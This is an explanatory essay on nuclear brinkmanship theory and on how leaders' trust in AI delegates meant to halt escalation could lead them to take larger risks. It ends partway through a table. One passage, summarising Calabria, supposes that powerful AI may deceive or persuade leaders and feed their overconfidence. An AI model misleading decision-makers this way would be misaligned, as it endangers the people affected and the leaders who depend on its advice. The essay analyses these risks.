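# Brinkmanship when leaders expect AI delegates to stop before catastrophe

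## How brinkmanship uses shared risk

Brinkmanship is a way of coercing a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of catastrophe until one side yields. The best-known cases are the Cold War crises over Berlin, Taiwan and Cuba, in which governments that did not want a nuclear war used the danger of one to pressure each other. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the practice its standard theory in 1960. He may also have helped to spread the word "brinkmanship", although Arms Control Wonk's essay *Thomas Schelling* (2017) notes that it already existed.

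A leader who trusts an automated system to halt escalation in time may be willing to push further than one who does not, and the rival may trust such a system too. The effect on the danger depends on how shared risk puts pressure on each side.

### Why a threat of nuclear war is hard to believe

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American strategists saw that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon each have a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a massive nuclear strike and still destroy the attacker. This capability can make any war more destructive than any dispute could justify. A threat to use it ought to settle any dispute if the other side believes it, but the state that carried out the threat would be destroyed in return. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls this a fundamental credibility problem.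 Credibility is the degree to which the target of a threat believes the threatener may carry it out, and a threat of deliberate nuclear war between two such states has very little. Both sides can also make the same threat, so it is unclear why the two threats don't cancel out.

The usual remedy for a weak threat is commitment, which means arranging things so that one would have to act. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) gives the example of American troops in Europe, whom Washington stationed there as a trip wire so that a Soviet attack would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to be involved at that moment. Schelling thought a threatener generally has to say "I will", because "I may" admits that the choice is still open, and the rival can then guess that a government free to choose would rather not be annihilated.

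Schelling's way around this was the "threat that leaves something to chance", a threat to raise the risk of a disaster that nobody would choose on purpose. In his wording, the threat becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The threatener gives up part of the decision, because accidents, false alarms and muddled decisions outside its control could also cause the disaster. A war can start this way even if no government wants one, so a rival who would dismiss a deliberate threat can still be frightened by this one.

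### The roped climbers

Schelling illustrates brinkmanship with two climbers roped together at the edge of a chasm. The edge is a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, with footing so irregular that neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how great the risk of slipping is. A climber who takes a step down endangers both of them without having to want either of them dead. If the edge were a sharp cliff, either climber could stand right beside it in perfect safety, and a threat to jump would convince nobody.

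A crisis then proceeds in steps. One side moves down the slope, for example by sending troops or putting forces on alert. The other side can give way, which ends the danger, or take its own step, which increases the danger for both. This continues until one side finds the slope too steep or somebody slips. If nobody slips, the side willing to bear more risk gets what it wanted. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a danger of war that the rival can see and that the side creating it cannot fully control.

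The risk has to be real. Schelling remarks that a government cannot just announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone a little less sure that matters will stay under control. He thought the landing of American troops in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky, and he analysed a hypothetical armoured column sent to reopen the road to Berlin in the same terms. Such a column might achieve very little militarily, but it would confront Moscow with the risk of a war that neither side wanted and that both might fail to prevent. On this view, a limited war puts pressure on an enemy even when the side that starts it does not expect to win the fighting, partly because it could lead to a much larger war.

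In his purest example, which is imaginary, a government sets down a box containing a roulette wheel that will spin once a day and start a total war if the wrong number comes up. The government tells the rival the odds and shows that only the rival's compliance will switch the box off. The government doesn't have to decide to go to war, or convince the rival that it would.

Schelling compares a 1% risk of disaster for each week of defiance to a steady weekly loss worth 1% of the disaster. One week of this risk may be bearable, but over ten weeks the chance of catastrophe reaches about 9.6%. He therefore insists that the other side must be able to comply quickly, before the accumulated risk grows too large for the threatener as well.

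A government that gets through such a crisis learns little about how dangerous it was. Schelling compares this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which gives the player no reason to conclude that the game is safe. If a government estimates the risk of war at a few per cent, goes ahead, and no war follows, the estimate may still have been right. A run of crises that ended well is weak evidence that the next one will end well too.

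### Chicken, and how much risk is worth taking

Game theorists call the underlying conflict chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver's best outcome is to hold course while the other swerves, and the second best is for both to swerve. Swerving alone is humiliating but much better than a crash, which happens if neither swerves and is the worst outcome for both. Each driver would therefore swerve if certain that the other would not, so each has a strong incentive to appear unwilling to swerve.

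Brinkmanship differs from plain chicken, where two drivers who both hold course are certain to crash, because holding firm for another round of a crisis brings only a chance of disaster. Schelling describes a driver who speeds up to frighten an armed hitchhiker into throwing his gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and sure to skid at exactly sixty, speeding up would be useless, since the driver would never go to sixty and the hitchhiker would know it. The tactic works because the danger rises gradually. But the driver can make the threat only by starting to carry it out, so the car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what is going on.

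A small calculation shows how much danger a leader should accept. Suppose the prize in dispute is worth 20 units, and the leader thinks there is an even chance that the rival yields if the leader holds firm. Holding firm is then worth 10 units on average, as long as nothing goes wrong. A catastrophe costs 990. Yielding counts as zero. If the chance of catastrophe is p, holding firm is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 990 × p,

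and this is better than zero as long as p is below 10 / (10 + 990), which is 1%. That figure is the leader's tolerable risk, the highest chance of catastrophe at which the leader still prefers holding firm to yielding. The numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody knows how to put a true figure on a nuclear war. What carries over to other numbers is the form of the ratio, with the expected gain on top and the gain plus the loss underneath.

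Changing one input at a time shows how each affects the tolerable risk. If the leader becomes certain that the rival will yield, the expected gain rises to 20 units and the tolerable risk to about 2%. If the leader would lose 5 units by yielding, in prestige or allies, the tolerable risk is 1.5%. If the catastrophe is about twice as bad, at 1,990 units, the tolerable risk falls to 0.5%.

Schelling reached the same ratio from the target's side. He gave the target of a threat a payoff of 0 for complying, 1 for defying the threat without disaster, and a loss of X if the disaster happens. The target does better to comply once the chance of disaster is above 1 / (1 + X). With X at 99, the same proportion as 10 to 990, that is again 1%. So 1% is both the most risk this leader will accept and the least that will make a rival with the same stakes back down. The contest is over which of them will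 accept more risk, or can make the other think so.

He then asked how large a threat should be, and found that it should be no larger than needed to work. Any threat may fail, because the threatener has misread the rival or because the message never arrived. Suppose the chance of failure is one in five, and a disaster would be 99 times as bad for the threatener as success would be good. A threat of certain war then has an expected loss of about 19 times the value of success. With those stakes, such a threat is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 1%. With a one-in-five chance of failure, a threat that creates only some risk of war is worth making if that risk is between roughly 1% and 4%. The best choice is just above 1%, which is enough to make the rival give way and keeps the expected harm from a failure lowest. This calculation leaves out the risk that disaster happens before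 the rival has had time to comply. Schelling treated that separately, and it is another reason to keep the threat small.

The one-step calculation leaves out risk that a leader has already survived, which matters in a long crisis. Suppose a leader will accept at most a 1% chance of nuclear war each week. If the rival looks as likely to yield in the tenth week as in the first, the leader has the same reason to hold on in both, but ten weeks at 1% carry a combined 9.6% chance of war. A leader who would have refused that risk on the first day can end up taking it without making any decision that looks unreasonable at the time.

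### What Powell's models add

Schelling described the contest but left open how it would play out between governments when neither can be sure what the other is thinking. The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into formal models. His central term is resolve, the maximum risk of suffering a nuclear strike that a state is willing to run in order to prevail. Resolve is higher the more a state values winning and the more it would lose by backing down, and lower the worse the catastrophe would be. The calculation above varied these same inputs. Resolve is the risk a state would accept if it knew that its rival would then quit, while the tolerable risk also accounts for the leader's doubts about whether the rival will quit. In the example, the leader's resolve is about 2%, and the tolerable risk is 1% given an even chance that the rival yields.

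Powell finds that crises don't occur when there is no uncertainty. The less resolute state knows that the other can always go one step further, so it never starts escalating, because it would run some risk and still have to back down. This holds even if the two governments don't know each other's exact limits, as long as both know which of them has the higher one. Crises happen when that is in doubt, because each side may then believe itself the more resolute and escalate, expecting the other to give in.

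Uncertainty plays two roles in the theory. Both sides enter a confrontation because they are unsure of each other's limits, and the confrontation is frightening because either side could slip into disaster by accident.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, modelled a crisis as a series of bids in which neither state is sure of the other's resolve. He found that the state with greater resolve may not prevail, and that in some cases a state's chance of prevailing falls as its resolve rises. He called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve, yet in a 2003 article he wrote that it is "fundamentally a contest of resolve". The two statements are consistent if the phrase means that states compete in resolve, without implying that the more resolute one wins.

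A calculation much cruder than Powell's game shows how the less resolute side can come out ahead. In this example, both leaders count catastrophe as a loss of 990 units. The first leader values the prize at 40 units but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the rival will yield. Holding firm is therefore worth 4 units, and the tolerable risk is 4 / (4 + 990), or 0.4%. The rival values the prize at only 20 units but thinks there is an even chance that the first leader will yield, which gives a tolerable risk of 1%. A step that carries a 0.7% risk will make the first leader back down, even though that leader values the prize twice as much. Beliefs about the other side matter as much as the stakes do, so anything that makes a leader more confident that the rival will yield also makes that leader more willing to take risks.

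The theory does not require anyone to enjoy danger. Powell complains that critics have often read it that way, including Richard Betts, whose study of nuclear crises describes Schelling's strategy as a "risk-maximizing approach". In Powell's account every step is a terrible choice, and states go on because backing down looks a little worse. He thinks the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 support this, although Trachtenberg also took the theory to imply an eagerness for risk. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials believed a nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one. They were willing to accept some risk of it, and that risk was being used deliberately to influence Soviet choices. This is a single case, but the top officials in it thought in roughly the way the model assumes.

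The balance of military strength plays almost no part in the older models, and Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, says this is largely by assumption. In some real crises, decision makers have faced a trade-off between power and risk, because using more force improves the chance of winning the fight but also raises the chance that it gets out of hand. When Powell adds this trade-off to the model, he finds that the challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The model also formalizes the stability–instability paradox, the old worry that a stable balance of nuclear forces makes smaller wars safer to fight. Powell measures the stability of the balance by how sharp the trade-off between power and risk is.

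*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model in the journal *International Organization*, describes states that fight a conventional war over an asset and risk accidental escalation to a nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state under certain conditions. One is that the challenger has a limited military option that can succeed without escalating further than the challenger wants. A state with such an option has some control over how much danger it creates, and relies less on that danger to persuade its opponent.

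### Do nuclear threats coerce anyone?

All of this is theory, and scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons give states any coercive power in practice. Two statistical studies in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions.

In one of them, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argued that when two nuclear powers face each other, the one with the nuclear advantage is willing to run more risk than its opponent. The political science blog Duck of Minerva summarised the consequence as greater "effective resolve", meaning that the other state is less likely to expect the superior one to back down. One way superiority could have this effect is by making the catastrophe somewhat less bad for the side that has it, which shrinks the denominator of the ratio above and raises the risk that side will tolerate.

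In the other study, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann rejected this. They used a dataset of 200 "compellent threats" made between 1918 and 2001, according to a 2014 commentary comparing the two studies from CNAS, a Washington think tank. A compellent threat is meant to make a rival do something or stop doing something, while a deterrent threat is meant to keep a rival from starting. Sechser and Fuhrmann expanded their case in a 2017 book, writing in its chapter on crisis bargaining, *Standoffs*, that nuclear weapons "fall short as instruments of coercion". According to a summary on the Cato Institute's event page for *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, they found that nuclear states have no more leverage in territorial disputes than other states, are no more likely to escalate an ongoing dispute, and make concessions just as often in high-stakes confrontations. They do think the weapons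 are extremely useful for deterrence.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kroenig compares nuclear powers with each other and asks whether the stronger one does better, while Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel anyone at all. Schelling would have expected compelling to be harder than deterring. He noted that a driver who parks across the road leaves the decision to collide to the other driver, but a driver who wants a parked car to move has to arrange to hit it unless it does. So shared risk could work well as a deterrent even if nuclear weapons have a poor record of compelling rivals.

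Counting outcomes can't easily settle the matter either. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the standard obstacles of choosing cases, dealing with selection effects and finding the right counterfactuals. Powell's models show how serious the selection effects might be. If states avoid a crisis whenever it is clear who would win, the clearest cases of nuclear pressure never enter a dataset. The crises on record are the doubtful ones, where one would expect the better-armed side to have at most a modest edge. That is a reason to be careful with the null result, though it doesn't show that Kroenig is right.

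The dispute matters less than it might seem for how automated systems affect brinkmanship. A leader can take a dangerous step because they believe the risk will move the rival, and the step is equally dangerous if they are wrong. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, leaders gain less from taking more risk, which weakens the case for encouraging them to take it.

### Delegates and stops

The climbers in Schelling's story can rely only on their own judgement and footing. An AI delegate is an automated system that a leader authorises to act, or to halt action, on the leader's behalf in a crisis. It might control drones near a disputed border, or monitor both sides' alert levels with the authority to order a unit to stand down. In a stop, the delegate halts escalation before catastrophe, like a device on the climbers' rope that is supposed to catch both of them after one slips.

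## How an expected stop changes one leader's willingness to take risk

For a leader with such a delegate, raw risk is the chance that a crisis step runs out of control if no delegate intervenes. Net risk is the chance of catastrophe that remains after allowing for the delegate's stop. The gap between them depends on the actual catch rate, which is the share of runaway escalations the delegate would halt. The leader can only estimate this share, and that estimate is the believed catch rate.

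Suppose for now that the rival knows nothing about the delegate and is as likely to yield as before. As in the earlier example, the leader will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe.

### Believed and actual catch rates

Without a delegate, raw risk and net risk are the same, and this leader refuses any step with a raw risk above 1%. Now suppose the leader acquires a delegate and believes that it will stop 90% of runaway escalations. A step with a raw risk of 10% then seems to carry a net risk of 1%, so the highest raw risk the leader will accept rises from 1% to 10%, even though the stakes and the leader's attitude to them haven't changed.

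In general, the raw risk that a leader will accept is the tolerable risk divided by the share of runaways that the leader expects the delegate to miss. The real danger is that raw risk multiplied by the share that the delegate does miss. Putting the two together gives

real risk = tolerable risk × (1 − actual catch rate) / (1 − believed catch rate).

For a leader who believes in a 90% catch rate and takes the 10% step, the outcome depends on how good the delegate really is:

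| Actual catch rate | Real risk of one step | Chance of catastrophe over ten such steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 0% | 10% | 65% |

Without a delegate, the same leader would run the risks in the first row. So a leader who pushes to the limit and judges the delegate correctly is no safer with it, because taking a bolder step cancels out the whole benefit. A leader who overrates the delegate runs five times the risk of a leader without one if it catches half the runaways, and ten times the risk if it catches none.

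The formula depends on the ratio of two miss rates, so overestimating the catch rate by nine points can matter a little or a lot. A leader who expects a 50% catch rate and gets 41% runs a real risk of about 1.2%. A leader who expects 99% and gets 90% runs a real risk of 10%, because that leader would accept a step that was certain to run out of control without the delegate. Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when the delegate is good and the leader thinks it is nearly perfect.

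A leader would be slow to learn of the mistake from experience. In this model, any runaway that the delegate misses is a catastrophe, so a leader who has come through several crises has never seen the delegate fail. If a leader takes ten steps, each with a 10% chance of a runaway, the chance that all ten end well is about 90% with a delegate that catches 90% of runaways and about 60% with one that catches half. Ten good outcomes are only about one and a half times as likely with the better delegate, so they are weak evidence that the leader has it.

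A leader may be unsure of the delegate's catch rate. Suppose the leader thinks the delegate is equally likely to catch 90% of runaways or to fail completely, perhaps because the rival has tampered with it. The average catch rate is then 45%, and a leader who works from that average accepts a raw risk of only about 1.8%. A leader who works from the advertised 90% accepts a raw risk of 10%, which leaves a real risk of 5.5% on average. A policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the underlying dilemma. Decision-makers want AI to reduce their uncertainty in a crisis, but relying on it makes them uncertain about whether and how the system will fail.

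### When a stop makes a crisis safer

All this assumes that the leader takes enough extra risk to use up all the safety the delegate seems to offer. A leader who takes less can end up safer. If the delegate really catches 90% of runaways, the crisis is safer as long as raw risk rises less than tenfold. For example, raising the raw risk from 1% to 4% leaves a real risk of 0.4%. If the delegate catches only half, the crisis is safer only if raw risk less than doubles, and the same rise to 4% leaves a real risk of 2%, which is worse than the 1% risk without a delegate. Road-safety researchers debate a similar effect, called risk compensation, in which drivers with better brakes use some of the improvement to drive faster.

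Leaders who underrate the delegate also face less real risk, and the less they count on it, the lower that risk is. A leader who expects the delegate to catch 50% of catastrophes, when it actually catches 90%, accepts a raw risk of 2% but runs a real risk of 0.2%. A leader who ignores the delegate completely runs a real risk of 0.1%.

Real crises also don't offer steps of every size. A government either sends a convoy or keeps it at home. Suppose the delegate catches 90% of runaways and the leader knows it. If the convoy's raw risk of catastrophe, meaning the risk without the delegate, is 0.5%, the leader would have sent it anyway, and the delegate cuts the risk to 0.05%. If the raw risk is 20%, the leader keeps the convoy at home with or without the delegate. But if the raw risk is 5%, the leader would back down without the delegate, ending the danger, and instead goes ahead because of it,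 creating a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

The leader considers this a good trade because holding firm is now worth about 5 units on average, while yielding is worth zero. But people in other countries who would suffer in the catastrophe and have no share in the prize get only the extra danger. They face this danger even though the leader in this case has judged the delegate correctly.

The calculation assumes that the leader's prospects after the delegate halts a runaway are as good as if nothing had happened. If a stop instead means losing the dispute, the acceptable raw risk falls from 10% to about 9.2%. If the leader also loses 50 units from humiliation, it falls to 6.5%, and the real risk is then 0.65% if the leader has judged the delegate accurately. So when a stop embarrasses the leader, some of the safety the delegate adds is preserved.

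The other assumption is that a big step is no more likely than a small one to make the rival yield. If that were true, nobody would take the big step. Suppose instead that a much riskier step makes the rival almost certain to yield. The leader's tolerable risk is then about 2%, as in the earlier example, and the acceptable raw risk is about 20%. Even if the leader is exactly right that the delegate has a 90% catch rate, the real risk is 2%, twice what it would be without a delegate.

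### Would leaders reason this way?

The practical claim is that leaders who feel protected from the worst outcome will take larger steps, and that they may feel more protected than they are. It doesn't depend on leaders calculating with a miss rate during a crisis.

In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, an essay for the Orion Policy Institute, Calabria (2026) argues that as AI performs better and armed forces build it further into nuclear affairs, it will threaten deterrence by making leaders overconfident, especially in crises. His example is a leader who overestimates how vulnerable an enemy's nuclear infrastructure is to a first strike. Such a leader may be more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces in the hope of disabling them.

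Calabria's leader misjudges the war, while the leader in the calculation above misjudges how reliably the delegate will stop. The two mistakes compound each other when one leader makes both. If an AI system persuades a leader that a first strike would cut the cost of war from 990 units to 490, the leader's tolerable risk doubles to 2%. If the same leader also believes that a delegate would catch 90% of runaways, the acceptable raw risk rises to 20%. If the delegate actually catches only half of them, the real risk is 10%.

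He also doubts that better technology will solve the problem. A powerful AI might make fewer routine errors but have more scope to deceive people, persuade them, or reinforce what they were already inclined to do. The catch-rate formula shows how a leader's growing confidence could cancel out an improvement. Suppose engineers raise a delegate's actual catch rate from 50% to 90%, while the leader's belief in it rises from 90% to 98%. The raw risk the leader will accept rises from 10% to 50%, and the real risk stays at 5%.

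This is a forecast, and the present-day facts in Calabria's essay give it little support. He accepts that the American arsenal is secure for now and could retaliate against any adversary. He finds AI used in the major powers' nuclear command systems for information flows, situational awareness and cybersecurity, none of which a leader could rely on to stop a crisis before catastrophe.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) put more of the blame on human judgement. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, they argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war without launching anything or even recommending a strike, by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming decision-makers with information. Speed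 and overload matter for trust in a stop because a leader with minutes to decide and too much to read has little chance to ask whether the delegate's advertised catch rate applies to the crisis at hand.

Blind spots can also make the catastrophe seem smaller to the leader. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American participants. Psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to keep pace with the number of deaths, and related biases increased support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strong punitive attitudes. Even participants who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American military deaths rose. Survey participants may not respond as heads of government facing retaliation would, but the result is a reason not to treat the 990 in the calculation as fixed.

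Scholars have long disagreed about how far such findings apply to officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, notes that realists typically expect officials to assess uncertainty without bias, while political psychologists often expect them to be overconfident. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* supports the psychologists' view and lists four biases in leaders' decisions. Besides overconfidence, they include the planning fallacy, or expecting one's plans to go better than such plans usually do, and the illusion of validity, or confidence in a judgement beyond what the evidence supports. Both would tend to raise the believed catch rate. On this account, authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on their biases.

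Leaders might also trust a delegate more than it deserves because it seems human. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, point out that people tend to see current language models as increasingly human, and so credit them with deliberation and judgement that the models only imitate. They expect this to strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces. They also worry that political and military leaders will come to hold the system, rather than themselves, morally responsible for what follows. They write about AI in decisions to go to war, but a leader who felt that a delegate would share the blame for a disaster might well accept a higher risk of one.

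*Devil on the Shoulder*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that AI decision support may bias nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force.

### Why leaders might stay cautious

The strongest reason for expecting restraint is that leaders and armed forces distrust machines in this area. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out the case. Armed forces want reliable systems and test them strictly. Leaders don't like to limit their own options over escalation, and states confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take chances with AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Taken literally, that promise would rule out a delegate that ended a nuclear exchange on its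 own authority, but not one that ordered a naval patrol to turn back.

The same article describes how this distrust may change over time. Early in a technology's life there are often "hype periods", when people think it works better than it does. As it improves, this can reverse and produce "trust gaps", when it works better than people think. A delegate adds danger in a hype period, when the believed catch rate is above the actual one, and makes crises safer in a trust gap, when the believed rate is below it.

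The article treats calibration, where expectations match reality, as the goal. For a leader who pushes to the limit, calibration only returns the danger to its level before there was a delegate. Strict testing is valuable because it can prevent the fivefold and tenfold errors in the table. But passing the tests also gives a leader good reason to rely on the delegate, and a leader who relies on it takes more risk, which cancels the safety it added. Distrust of machines prevents this only while it lasts.

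It is also unclear whether distrust of AI in nuclear affairs would extend to a stop. Much of the worry is about systems that might start a war by mistake. A system that can only stop a war looks like a precaution, so a leader who would never automate a launch might adopt it without much hesitation. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

Fear of war is an older source of restraint than the expectation that an AI delegate will stop. Zatsepina (2026) describes the realist view that the threat of mutual destruction compels rational actors to be cautious, and argues that AI disrupts deterrence by adding speed, opacity and algorithmic bias. The Cuban missile crisis is the usual evidence that fear restrains leaders. When a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October 1962, Kennedy chose not to retaliate, and he and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next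 day. Chatham House, the London policy institute, cites the same crisis to show how dangerous overconfidence can be. Both readings may be right, since leaders could have been overconfident going into the crisis and frightened by the end.

But those leaders were restrained largely by a fear of losing control, and a delegate they trusted to halt a runaway crisis would weaken that fear more than any other. If leaders are cautious because they fear what they can't stop, their past caution supports the worry that they would take more risks with such a delegate. It would count against that worry only if they were cautious for reasons a stop wouldn't affect, such as a general horror of nuclear weapons or a dislike of confrontation. We can't separate these motives using the historical record, because no leader in it had a trusted stop.

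### What experiments have measured

A war game or survey experiment could test this directly by varying whether players have an automated safeguard and measuring how far they escalate. A search for such a study from 2025 or 2026 found none, though one may exist. For now, the claim that leaders would push further rests on the arguments above and on experiments about related questions.

The closest of these, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), measured how far people trust advice from a machine. The researchers surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, matched for age and university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or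 to an adversary. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, in 6.5% of cases against 11.6%. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human, but they switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%). The description of the testing had little effect on the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among the public clearly more agreed than disagreed.

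Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust, and suggest that military education may help. This is some support for the idea that trained people would not wildly overrate a delegate. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were students with no command experience whose mistakes had no consequences. The description that swayed them was also unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an adviser with a good test record was no more likely to be correct. In real life a test record ought to be informative, so it is sensible to follow it. But the result shows that people's trust can depend on what they are told about a system's testing, and a leader will mostly know a delegate's catch rate from what others say about it.

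The paper also cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A higher actual catch rate may therefore lead people to place more unwarranted trust in a delegate, and the calculation showed that such trust does the most harm when a system is already very good.

None of this measures whether people take more risk when they feel protected. Overrating a machine's identification of an aircraft affects escalation only if the person then acts more boldly. Other recent experiments address different parts of the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, studied how British MPs and members of the public respond to receiving an automated nuclear threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) uses AI models to play out simulated nuclear crises, partly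 because experiments on that scale with people would be too expensive.

A modest version with human players should still be possible. Each player could face the same crisis and choose how much raw risk to take. Some would have no safeguard, and others would have one that they are told catches 90% of runaways. If the second group chose ten times as much raw risk as the first, the real danger would be the same for both groups, even if the safeguard worked as described. If they chose three times as much, their real danger would be 70% lower than the first group's if the safeguard worked as described, but 50% higher if it caught only half of runaways.

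## What a delegate would have to do to stop a crisis in time

Whether a delegate would catch 90% of runaway escalations depends on what catching one involves. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope on which a leader can slip well before reaching the chasm, so there is no last safe step at which a delegate could call a halt.

A delegate that halts at a fixed line does not reduce the risk from the steps before it. Suppose a crisis has five steps, with raw risks of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, and the delegate never fails to halt its leader before the fifth. The first four steps together still carry a 7.3% chance of catastrophe, compared with 14.7% for all five, so the delegate removes only about half of the danger. Halting one step earlier would lower the risk to 3.5%, but the leader could then put less pressure on the rival. The delegate also wouldn't know these numbers, because no government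 has a table of how often each kind of crisis step ends in war.

Stopping a crisis is harder once it has begun to run out of control. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists, argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2022) that escalation is more like a series of steps than one continuous slide. A mishap leaves the two sides worse off, perhaps already harmed, but still able to choose between backing down and going further. Each step would therefore give a delegate a chance to act. But they also think that strong emotions produce tipping points, where little changes until one event sets off a much larger shift. A delegate that waited for gradual signs of trouble could miss a tipping point entirely.

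### The stages of a stop

To stop a crisis in time, a delegate has to notice that escalation is getting out of control and work out whether the other side's moves are accidents or orders. It needs the authority and the means to hold back its own side's forces in the time available. The rival then has to stop too. This assumes the delegate would choose to stop when it should, which depends on how such systems behave in a crisis.

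If each of the five stages works 90% of the time and failures are independent, the whole stop works only 59% of the time. For the stop to work 90% of the time, each stage would have to work about 98% of the time. If failures tend to occur together, the stop works more than 59% of the time, but never more often than the least reliable stage.

Backups may not help, because copies of the same software share the same faults. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, give the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007.

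A runaway is hard to notice partly because it may give little warning. Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. He modeled this as a game in which each side has a known chance of attacking for no good reason. If both hold back, each gets 1. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and both get 0 if they attack together. With these payoffs, a rational player holds back if the other's chance of an irrational attack is below 50% and attacks if it is above. Each side's fear of the other's fear therefore had no effect below the threshold and made war certain above it, whereas Schelling had expected it to increase the danger step by step.

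A delegate watching two calculating governments might therefore see nothing unusual until the moment of attack. In Schelling's very simple game, a gradual spiral arose only when he assumed that players shoot out of nervousness and make each other more nervous. A delegate would have a better chance of seeing that spiral build, which suggests that frightened people may give more warning than calm ones.

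A delegate sensitive enough to catch most runaways would also halt a lot of harmless incidents. Suppose one incident in a hundred is the start of a runaway, and the delegate flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 incidents it would call nearly 60 halts, only nine of them for runaways. After about fifty needless halts, a leader might well have switched it off. Armed forces would object too, because they want nuclear weapons always ready to fire at short notice and never fired by accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, thinks it is effectively impossible to guarantee both.

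Telling accident from intent is hard because some escalation falls between the two. In accidental escalation, as Horowitz and colleagues define it, a state does something escalatory without meaning to, through a malfunction or a lapse of control. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it has crossed one of its rival's red lines. A delegate that looked only for malfunctions would treat an inadvertent move as normal, since everyone involved was following orders.

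A delegate's decisions can also be no better than its evidence. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches with its highest level of confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and correctly reported a malfunction. He later described "a funny feeling in my gut". A delegate relying on the same satellite data would have needed independent evidence, or instructions to doubt such a report, to reach the same conclusion. Engineers would have to train a delegate on simulations because there have been almost no nuclear attacks.

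If the delegate gets this right and orders its side's forces to stand down, a drone under its control will obey. People may not, since a commander can ignore even his own superior in the middle of a war. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Sir Arthur Harris, who ran its bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Pauly and McDermott describe how Harris refused and went on bombing cities, and only 6% of his bomb tonnage the following month went to oil targets.

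The delegate's instructions are another weak point. Schelling observed that someone acting on delegated authority can't necessarily reach the decision a president would have reached with his advisers, and that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. Likewise, the rules a leader writes in peacetime for when the delegate should stop may not fit the crisis that occurs.

The rules also have to cover loss of contact. The Soviet Perimeter system is a warning, although accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and then could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. A delegate meant to stop a crisis would have to hold fire when it lost contact, and a government that fears losing its leaders to a surprise attack may not accept that.

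Even a delegate that does everything right controls only one side. The rival has to see that the forces have stopped, believe that the halt is genuine, and want to stop too. The rival may easily see that a ship has stopped firing but find it hard to tell whether its earlier shots came from a fault. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out that it is hard to signal that something was an accident when software is involved.

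### Where the chance comes from

Schelling's list of ways a war could start by mistake includes accident, false alarm, mechanical failure, panic, madness and mischief. Some of these are much easier for a delegate to deal with than others.

| Source of chance | Could a delegate control it? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accident | Partly | Block some faults before they do harm; afterwards, hold back the response |
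| Unauthorised action by subordinates | Yes, if it controls a lock on the weapon | Prevent firing; subordinates may ignore a mere order |
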